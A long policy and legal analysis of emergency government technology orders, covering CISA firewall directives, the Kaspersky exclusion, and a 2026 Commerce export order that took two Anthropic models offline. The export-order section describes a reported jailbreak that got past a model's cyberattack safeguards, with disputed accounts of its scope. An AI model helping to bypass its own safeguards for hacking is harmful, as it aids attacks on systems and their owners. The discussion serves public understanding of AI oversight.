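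### The Cisco firewall order from discovery to follow-up

A firewall filters the traffic entering a network, so an intruder who controls one is well placed to move deeper into the network. Dille, writing for the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that government agencies first contacted Cisco in May 2025 about attacks on some of its firewalls. CISA issued its order about four months later. Investigators and Cisco probably needed much of that time to find the flaws and write the updates, and an early announcement would have alerted attackers before agencies had a fix. Still, most agencies got about a day to address a problem that parts of the government had been studying since the spring.

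CISA's *ED 25-03* required agencies to immediately identify all their Cisco firewalls of certain types. By the end of the next day, they had to copy the memory of each physical device facing the public internet and send it to CISA for analysis. If CISA found an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately, without switching it off, and work with CISA to remove the intruder. If CISA found none, the agency had to install Cisco's updates by the same deadline.

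Cisco was about to stop supporting some of the older devices, and agencies had to disconnect these permanently by 30 September. An agency that could not do so could keep using a device, but it had to install the latest updates and tell CISA which essential work depended on the device and when the agency would retire it.

By 2 October each agency had to send CISA a complete inventory with details of what it had done. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told reporters that CISA knew of hundreds of these devices in government and wanted to use the directive to find out how many there were and how many had intruders. CISA therefore ordered emergency action before it knew the scale of the problem. An official ordering a halt to an AI system may also not know how many copies are running or where.

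The inventories showed that agencies had marked some devices as "patched" after installing versions that were still vulnerable. CISA announced this on 12 November, seven weeks after the order, and issued its *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* (2025) the same day. The Record reported that CISA was also tracking active exploitation. The agencies may well have acted in good faith and chosen the wrong update in a hurry. CISA caught the mistake because it could compare their claims with the software versions they had installed. If it had asked only whether they had finished, it would presumably have recorded the devices as safe.

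CISA had until 1 February 2026 to report on progress and unresolved problems to the Secretary, the National Cyber Director, the White House budget office and the government's chief information security officer. According to SecurityWeek (2026), CISA disclosed in April 2026 that attackers had used the same flaws to infect at least one agency with Firestarter, malware that gave them a lasting way back in. Updates did not remove it, so an agency could have installed everything Cisco supplied and still had an intruder.

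Seven months after issuing its one-day emergency order, CISA updated it to cover more devices and set new emergency deadlines for the same two flaws. Agencies had to complete new checks and updates by 24 April and hard reset the equipment by 30 April. FedRAMP (2026) applied the April update deadline to cloud providers too.

### Enforcement without fines

CISA cannot fine an agency, and a fine would achieve little because it would only move money within the government. CISA relies instead on agencies' legal duty to comply, frequent reporting and pressure from the White House.

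Separate sections of the U.S. Code require agencies to comply with CISA's binding operational directives and its emergency directives, but CISA has no penalty of its own to impose. CyberScoop's *CISA tells agencies to stop using unsupported edge devices* was therefore right about the practical difficulty, but it overstated the legal position when it said that CISA has no authority to make agencies carry out binding operational directives. Nick Andersen, then a senior CISA official, told reporters that the directive on unsupported devices was less about "forcing" agencies than about working with them to find a solution. That directive, issued on 5 February 2026, gave agencies three months to list the outdated equipment at the edge of their networks and a year to replace items on CISA's list. Cooperation suits a programme of that length better than it suits an order due the next night.

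Reporting requirements put pressure on named officials. In the SolarWinds case, each department's chief information officer had to attest that the affected devices were disconnected or switched off. For binding operational directives, CISA sends agencies scorecards on their progress. For the Ivanti order, CISA also had to report on progress across the government by 1 June 2024, to the same group of senior officials who would later receive the Cisco report.

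The Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, has the strongest powers. It oversees agencies' compliance and can restrict their technology spending or recommend a smaller budget. Congress receives an annual report on its enforcement actions. The office also ran CyberStat, a series of review meetings with agencies. FCW's *CISA touts CDM, CyberStat as key cyber compliance tools* (2020) reported that CISA had taken over much of the technical work and wanted to use these reviews to check what agencies had told it and to help those that were struggling. Help is often more useful than a budget cut, which would make it harder for an agency to replace old equipment.

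The budget office can revise or repeal a CISA binding operational directive that conflicts with its policies, and the Secretary's powers are subject to the President's direction. An agency that thinks a directive is mistaken can therefore take its complaint to the White House, while a private company has to go to court.

### How often agencies comply

The best compliance figures come from GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020), which examined five binding operational directives and a random sample of 12 agencies with large cybersecurity budgets. It excluded the only emergency directive that existed at the time, so its figures describe compliance with the slower kind of order.

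A directive of May 2015 gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws that the Department of Homeland Security found by scanning their systems from the internet. Before that, no rule had set a time limit. The results covered all the civilian agencies:

| Year beginning 21 May | Flaws fixed within 30 days | Median days to fix | Average days to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 58% | 16 | 53 |
| 2016 | 87% | 6 | 18 |
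| 2017 | 85% | 6 | 13 |
| 2018 | 61% | 11 | 34 |

Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws on time. These data are reliable because the department's scans could confirm whether a flaw was gone. They suggest that setting a clear deadline and checking regularly works, though agencies were probably improving for other reasons too. The average fix times are much higher than the medians because a few flaws stayed open for a very long time, and an attacker may need only one of them.

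Officials blamed the poor final year on a 35-day government shutdown, but the shutdown itself can't easily explain the whole drop. If flaws had appeared evenly through the year and agencies had missed the deadline for every one found during the shutdown or in the month before it, the rate would have fallen from 85% to only about 70%. A backlog after the shutdown may explain the rest.

Agencies did far worse when the work was inside their networks. In September 2016 a directive gave them 45 days to deal with flaws in firewalls and other network equipment. After six months they had fixed about half the devices, and they did not report finishing all of the roughly 11,000 until October 2018, nearly two years late. Officials said agencies had struggled to replace large numbers of old devices, some of which supported essential work. Of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed, five met the deadline and five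 sent in plans for finishing later. The other two could not show that they had completed the work, although the department had recorded every agency as finished.

This contradiction arose because the department accepted agencies' own reports. It had used internet scans to independently check compliance with only two of the five directives. For the other three, its scanners could not detect much of the equipment, and it lacked the staff to inspect by hand. GAO recommended checking selected agencies based on risk, and the department agreed to have a strategy for this by September 2020. The Cisco episode five years later suggests that self-reporting was still a weak point, though CISA had become better at spotting reporting errors.

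The department also fell behind on its own work. One of the directives required it to assess the government's most important systems, but it completed only 61 of the 142 assessments due in fiscal year 2018 and 73 of the 142 due the following year. A body that issues urgent orders needs enough staff to carry out its own part of them. The department had also been slow to consult the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's technical standards body. Officials there said they often saw a directive only one or two weeks before its release, and that the department did not always use their comments.

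### The three-day rule of 2026

CISA has shortened its standing deadlines. Agencies had 30 days to fix critical flaws under the 2015 directive and 15 days under its 2019 replacement. On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which cuts the limit to three days for the most dangerous flaws. Inside Privacy reported that CISA linked the change to AI, which has increased the number of flaws found and left less time to fix them before attackers strike.

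The three-day limit applies when a flaw meets four conditions:

- The affected system is exposed to the public internet.
- Attackers are already known to be using the flaw.
- They can exploit it automatically.
- It gives them total control of the system.

The agency must also investigate whether anyone has already used the flaw to break in. In exchange, CISA (2026) lets agencies defer work on lower-risk flaws. This trade is sensible because an agency that treats hundreds of flaws as equally urgent will probably fix some dangerous ones late.

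The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It noted that agencies may struggle to establish whether attackers can automate an attack, and that the guidance does not address flaws that have no fix. The older figures support some of this scepticism. In the best years under the 2015 directive, the median repair took six days, twice the new limit. But that directive covered a wider group of flaws, and agencies can now concentrate on fewer.

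Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the new timetable, so it is too early to know how well they will meet it. The directive does not bind contractors directly, but agencies must review their contracts to make sure that companies running systems for them can meet the same deadlines. Wiley Rein expects the requirements to spread through future contracts.

A standing rule like this may reduce the need for emergency orders. Agencies know in advance which conditions trigger the three-day limit, so they can arrange staff and test their procedures before a dangerous flaw appears.

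### The Kaspersky case

Most of these orders dealt with flaws that a software company could repair, but the Kaspersky directive was about the company itself. Kaspersky Lab is a Russian cybersecurity firm whose antivirus programs, like most such products, have deep access to a computer's files. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the programs. The department was concerned about ties between some Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and about Russian laws that could compel the company to help the state. It feared that Russia could exploit the software with or without the company's cooperation.

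The department issued a binding operational directive that gave agencies 30 days to find out whether they had the software, 60 days to make a removal plan, and 90 days to start carrying it out. They then had to report every 30 days until they had finished. By April 2018 every agency had either removed the products or attested that it had none. Compliance was much better than for the network equipment, probably because there was so little to remove. Ten of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample found no Kaspersky software.

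Kaspersky had no hearing before the directive, but the department invited it to respond in writing while agencies were still searching for the software and planning its removal. The company responded on 10 November, and on 6 December the department confirmed the directive unchanged, a week before agencies had to begin removal. Kaspersky could therefore argue its case before the most damaging step was required, but the two sampled agencies that had the software did not wait. One removed it before the 60-day deadline, and the other finished on 6 December, the day of the final decision. The announcement had also damaged the company's reputation with other customers from the start.

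In the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2018, signed on 12 December 2017, Congress banned the whole federal government from using Kaspersky products and services starting 1 October 2018. The ban went further than the directive, which had not covered the military's sensitive systems or Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. A later Secretary could have withdrawn the directive, but only Congress could repeal the ban.

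Kaspersky sued twice. In the first suit, filed on 18 December 2017, it argued that the department had denied it due process by acting before hearing from it, and had relied too heavily on press reports. In the second, filed the following February, it argued that the statute was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or group without trial, which the Constitution forbids. A district judge dismissed both suits in May 2018. The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissals on 30 November 2018, in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. Department of Homeland Security*.

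The court held that Congress had passed the statute to protect government computers, not to punish Kaspersky, and that Congress could reasonably remove a risk without proving that the company had done anything wrong. The judges also gave weight to the limited burden on Kaspersky, which had lost the federal government as a customer but could still sell to everyone else. By the company's own account, its federal licences were worth less than $54,000, about 0.03% of its American subsidiary's annual US sales.

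The court never decided whether the directive was lawful, because it found that Kaspersky lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. A company suing in federal court must show that a ruling in its favour would probably remedy its injury. The statute barred the same products, so cancelling the directive would not have brought back the government's business, and the judges did not think it would repair Kaspersky's reputation either.

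The ruling is good authority that Congress may name a supplier and exclude it from government systems for security reasons. It does not establish that an agency may do the same by directive without first hearing from the supplier, or that Kaspersky's opportunity to respond in writing was adequate. It also left open the general test for when a prior hearing is required, which mattered again when the government excluded Anthropic in 2026. The court's reasoning that the burden on Kaspersky was limited would be much harder to apply to an order that stopped a company from serving any customers. The Commerce Department did not ban Kaspersky's sales to the American public until June 2024, when it used a separate power over foreign technology.

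In December 2019, a year after the ruling, Congress amended section 3553 to say that it does not require the Secretary to notify a private company before issuing a binding operational directive. The amendment does not mention emergency directives, for which the Secretary must still have procedures for notifying third parties who may be affected. A supplier therefore has a slightly better statutory claim to notice of an emergency directive than of a binding operational directive, even though CISA has less time to prepare an emergency directive. The amendment also leaves open whether the Constitution requires notice, because Congress cannot remove a right to due process by statute.

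## The June 2026 export order that took two AI models offline

When the Trump administration decided in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's AI models, it had no emergency power like TSA's, because Congress had not given any agency a general power to halt a commercial AI model. The Commerce Department therefore used export control law, which restricts what Americans may send abroad or share with foreign nationals. It applied this law to a service that Anthropic sells over the internet without giving customers copies of the models. It is unclear whether the law covers such a service, because the dispute ended before a court could decide.

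### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had warned that its Mythos model was good at hacking and had not released it widely. Fable 5, which runs on the Mythos 5 model, was the public version, with safeguards meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Commerce's letter |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases the models | 3 before |
| 12 June | Commerce sends its letter, and Anthropic disables both models | 0 |
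| 18 June | Four members of Congress send Commerce their questions | 6 |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer, sues the government | 11 |
| 26 June | Commerce lets named organisations use Mythos 5 | 14 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | 18 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns for the public | 19 |

The government had examined Fable 5 before its public release. Anthropic said that its own staff, US officials, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to the company said that the government had also approved the release, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

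Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies it with computing power, reportedly triggered the order by warning the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then argued in several calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that officials gave the company 90 minutes to pull its newest model and had not previously told it of any national security threat. According to CEPA, a foreign policy institute, less than 24 hours passed between the complaint and the shutdown.

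The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, told Amodei that the company needed a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement applied "until further notice" (News Times, 2026). Unlike a TSA directive, Lutnick's order had no expiry date and needed nobody else's approval. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

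Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access while it was still evaluating the models. Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access, and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that they might include some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

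Talks began at once and continued almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including people at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. The next day, Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department, along with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Anthropic had good reason to settle quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had recently filed confidentially to go public and that its latest valuation was above $900 billion.

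Commerce first eased the order after fourteen days. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported a second letter from Lutnick, who cited "significant progress" in the talks. Commerce no longer required a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic described the approved users as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The controls on Fable 5 did not change, so the more powerful model came back before the one with the safeguards. This makes some sense, because Commerce had chosen which organisations could use Mythos 5, which it could not do for Fable 5.

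Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The promise about future models is the most important because it gave the government a say over products that the June letter did not mention.

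### Two accounts of the danger

In the first letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a more detailed public account, which Rozenshtein summarised. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyber weapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, and used export controls only after the company refused.

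Anthropic described a much smaller problem, saying that the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic said that no developer could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, and that recalling models on these grounds would stop nearly all new releases.

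The comparison with GPT-5.5 is the best part of this argument. If a rival's model could do the same work without a bypass, removing Fable 5 did very little to hinder a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's point that the flaws were minor is less convincing. Someone who finds only small bugs has still bypassed the safeguard, and might use the same request to find something worse in more important software. Outsiders could not judge this in June. By Anthropic's account, the government had given the company only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics.

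The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had, though both accounts could be accurate. A company could refuse a request within ninety minutes but probably could not repair a safeguard in that time.

Connecting the jailbreak to the order that followed is harder. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a Russian spy, yet Commerce's order formally did not restrict American users. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, which already prohibits use of its products from within China. Officials most likely wanted the model withdrawn and used export control because it was the fastest tool they had. This suggests that the available legal power shaped the order more than the danger did, though the foreign intelligence risk could still be real.

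Much of the evidence is still not public. Commerce sent its letters privately, and the public learned their wording mainly from reporters who obtained copies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns. Without that information, nobody outside the talks can tell whether the eighteen days of controls made the model safer or only made the company more cooperative.

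### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter was an is-informed letter, a notice to one company that specified exports now need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at Commerce, can send such a letter without publishing anything or taking comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a broader public rule. A typical letter therefore concerns a physical product and a known customer, whereas the Anthropic letter covered every foreign national in the world.

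One of the two legal grounds was section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows Commerce to place interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

The other was section 744.22(b) of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It lets the Bureau require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a "military-intelligence" user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia and Venezuela. In a note to clients, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for finding such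 a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person regardless of country or purpose.

The military-intelligence rule lets Commerce quickly send letters to single companies, but it covers only certain countries, so it doesn't justify requiring a licence for a Canadian programmer. The emerging-technology power isn't confined to those countries, but it requires procedures that Commerce may have skipped, as members of Congress soon pointed out. Commerce would have had to argue that the two together authorised an order that neither clearly authorised alone.

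Both grounds also assume that Anthropic was exporting something.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Suppose a customer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question and gets an answer. Rozenshtein distinguished three things in this exchange that export law could apply to: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

Export rules apply most clearly to the models' weights. Sending them abroad would be an ordinary export, and showing them to a foreign national inside the United States would probably be a "deemed export", which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign staff, who were among the first people Commerce exempted for Mythos 5. Commerce thus gave up the best-supported part of its order after two weeks, while keeping the more doubtful part in force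 for Fable 5.

The models' answers might also count as exports. Export rules cover "technology", which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. If a foreign hacker asks a model for help building a controlled cyber weapon, the reply may be controlled technology, and the user has received it. Rozenshtein thought this theory arguable. However, Lutnick's letter imposed controls on the models and did not identify any dangerous category of answers or any controlled item they would help someone build. Most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with weapons, so justifying a ban on every answer would require proof that Anthropic's filters could not catch the dangerous ones.

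The order cut off access to the models, and the main obstacle to treating access as an export is Commerce's own past opinions. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau advised companies that letting a foreign customer use software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives no source code or technology. Mayer Brown reported that companies had widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the Bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

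*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, also relies on the rules for what counts as a "release", the act that makes something a deemed export. When the Bureau revised these rules in 2016, it explained that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release. Theoretical or potential access isn't one either, because a release has to reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user sees the model's answer but learns nothing about its weights, design or source code.

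The government's best reply is that access allows distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train a new model that imitates it. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, access begins to look like a slow transfer of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including China's DeepSeek, of distillation, so the company would have found the argument awkward to answer.

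The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. A determined engineer can work backwards from object code to something like the source, but the rules still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that access to a model likewise shouldn't count as a release just because distillation is possible.

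The comparison is good but incomplete. The object-code exclusion concerns foreign nationals inside the United States, so it doesn't directly help a user in Toronto. For that user, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic had sent the model out of the country, even though only the model's answer had crossed the border. Distillation also depends on volume, so it could justify limiting customers who send millions of suspicious queries, but it hardly justifies stopping a foreign programmer from asking a single question.

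The House of Representatives seems to have thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau authority over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, but the bill was still pending in June. A court would not treat the bill as conclusive, because Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already have. Together with the three opinions, however, the bill makes Commerce's position look weak.

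Another possible defence was that the rules exempt software already widely available to the public. That argument seems less promising because, although hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5, Anthropic had never published the software itself.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, when the letter was still secret and its exact grounds could only be guessed. The essay, written after Bloomberg had published the letter, called the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The later view is better supported. Commerce could probably have restricted foreign access to the weights, and perhaps to some kinds of answers, but a ban on all foreign use depended on a reading of "export" that the Bureau had rejected for years.

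### Questions from Congress

On 18 June Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked what the factual basis was for the military-intelligence finding and who had carried out the technical tests. They asked whether other models, including ones that anyone can download, had the same abilities, and whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard. They also asked when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had a chance to see the evidence and fix the problem.

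The members asked what would persuade Commerce to withdraw the requirement or grant a licence, how long each would take, and who in the administration would decide. Those answers would have helped Anthropic on the first evening. CISA's order to disconnect Ivanti products included the steps for reconnecting them, but officials told Anthropic only that the restrictions would end once it had addressed the government's security concerns.

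The members' sharpest legal question was whether Commerce had followed section 4817(b)(2)(B), which they understood to require consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology to control. If Commerce had not followed it, they asked what entitled the department to skip it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, testified at a House hearing in July that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but Kessler said that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the same process. This is a fair description of is-informed letters, but it doesn't settle the members' question, because Lutnick had also relied on the emerging-technology power, which they believed had its own review requirement.

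Kessler would not confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, adding that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether the Bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in Commerce. If the Center did its evaluation before the letter was sent, it must have worked very fast or started before Amazon's warning, but it is unclear which from Kessler's reported answers.

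Members of both parties were uneasy about the method. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

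### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic did not sue over the export order. It already had lawsuits against the government over a separate attempt to exclude it from military contracts, and it was negotiating to get its models back. Instead, a customer sued: Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is American but built its product on Anthropic's models with help from Canadian developers working in Canada. Those developers would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept American users online.

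Legion filed *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. The company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a preliminary injunction. Legion called the harm "existential", arguing that a company can't win back the ground it loses during a suspension.

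The government withdrew the order a week later, and Legion then dropped the case. Its lawyers at Spencer Fane confirmed this at the end of July in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer, one of the lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, and a ruling would have been uncertain anyway because Congress has limited the courts' review of export controls.

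The outcome left Commerce in a strong position. Its three old advisory opinions on cloud computing make the legal theory doubtful, but no judge has rejected it, and Lutnick has reserved the right to use it again. The next company to receive such a letter will have only hours to decide, and most would comply rather than risk criminal penalties with only those opinions and a blog essay to support their case.

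### Other powers the government could have used

Commerce could have published a general control instead of sending a private letter. Mayer Brown suggested a temporary category on the export control list, 0Y521, which would let the Bureau describe the abilities that worry it and apply the same rule to every developer. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule had put the weights of some advanced models on the list in January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". A published control would have been fairer and easier to predict, but it would still have depended on treating remote access as an export.

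The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most American sanctions, lets the President restrict many dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. It fits better than export law in one respect, because it covers services as well as goods, and the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud-based services. But the act's Berman Amendment forbids the President to restrict "informational materials", which at least arguably include text that a model writes for a user abroad. The Treasury also has no equivalent of the is-informed letter. The Harvard Law Review essay described this route as even shakier than the one Commerce chose.

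Commerce's technology supply-chain rules come from Executive Order 13873 of 2019, and the department used them to ban Kaspersky's American sales in 2024. They cover technology that reaches Americans from foreign adversaries. They might support an order against a Chinese AI service operating in the United States, but they are a poor basis for stopping an American company from serving customers in Canada.

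The Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly lets the President make companies produce things. The President can require a firm to put defence contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. In principle, the President could reserve so much of a company's computing capacity for the government that its customers lost access. This would be a strange way to deal with an unsafe model, because the government would be demanding more of it. The act also restricts the President's power to control the general distribution of materials in the civilian market, unless they are scarce and essential to defence. President Biden used the act in 2023 to make developers of the most powerful models report on their training and safety tests. Officials could learn of a danger sooner from such reports, but a reporting requirement would not let them stop a model.

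The export order led Anthropic to withdraw an American product from American customers on 12 June, although no existing power clearly allowed the government to order that withdrawal directly. The order had this effect only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality. A company that had verified every customer's nationality could have obeyed the letter of the order and kept serving the whole United States, even with the jailbreak still working. Models that anyone can download are even harder to control. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating them.

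### The voluntary framework

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump had signed an order that appeared to rule out this sort of intervention. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, told the National Security Agency and CISA to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Models above a threshold become "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen their defences. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes all of this as voluntary. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* adds that a developer can ask whether an unreleased model qualifies as covered.

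Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. This disclaimer limits what officials can do under the executive order, but it removes none of the powers Commerce already had under export law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, observes that the same section creates the main thing a mandatory system would need, a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

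The order's framework did not yet exist when Commerce acted against Anthropic, or when the government turned to OpenAI two weeks later. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had shown officials the model beforehand and was limiting the release at their request. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI described the limited release as a short-term step. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch.

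OpenAI received a request rather than an order like Anthropic's, but it had obvious reasons to agree because its main competitor's best public model was still offline when it decided. Kessler made this connection in July, when a member of Congress asked how the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. He replied that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

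### Whether this is licensing

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary system of preapproval, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reached the same conclusion, arguing that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, all without a statute. It warned that a president could use this control to favour friends, for example by giving one political party but not the other early access to a new model before an election.

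The administration can answer that it has never required a licence to release a model in the United States, and that OpenAI could legally have refused the request. Both points are legally correct, and two cases in one month are not much evidence of a permanent system. There was also no sign in June that Commerce planned to send similar letters to other developers whose models had comparable abilities.

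Even so, the critics have the stronger argument about how this works in practice. A company that knows the government can take its product off the market within hours will not treat a request from the same officials as optional. The word "licensing" is still misleading, because it suggests more order than there was. An ordinary licensing system has published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a way to appeal a refusal. Developers faced the delay of licensing without these protections. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the system "almost vibes-based" in remarks reported by PYMNTS. He blamed a lack of preparation, since the administration had dismissed the risks and had not hired the experts to assess them.

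Publishing the framework might have answered some of this criticism, but the administration reportedly finished it in early August and kept it secret. There is a case for keeping the test itself secret, because a detailed list of what the government looks for could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is much harder to justify. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, wrote on 13 October that the public still did not know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating developers can also share their models with foreign governments. The last question has practical consequences for the UK's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable 5 before its release and then lost access in June.

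## The 2026 orders removing Anthropic from government systems

About three months before the export order, the Trump administration tried to remove Anthropic from government systems through procurement orders, which control what agencies and their contractors buy and use. The public version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, kept running throughout, and nobody ordered the company to stop selling it. Unlike the export order, these orders led to court rulings on how much evidence, notice and legal authority the government needs to exclude an American AI company, and two courts reached opposite answers within a month of each other.

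### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

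The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (the administration now says Secretary of War), ordered officials to put similar wording in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

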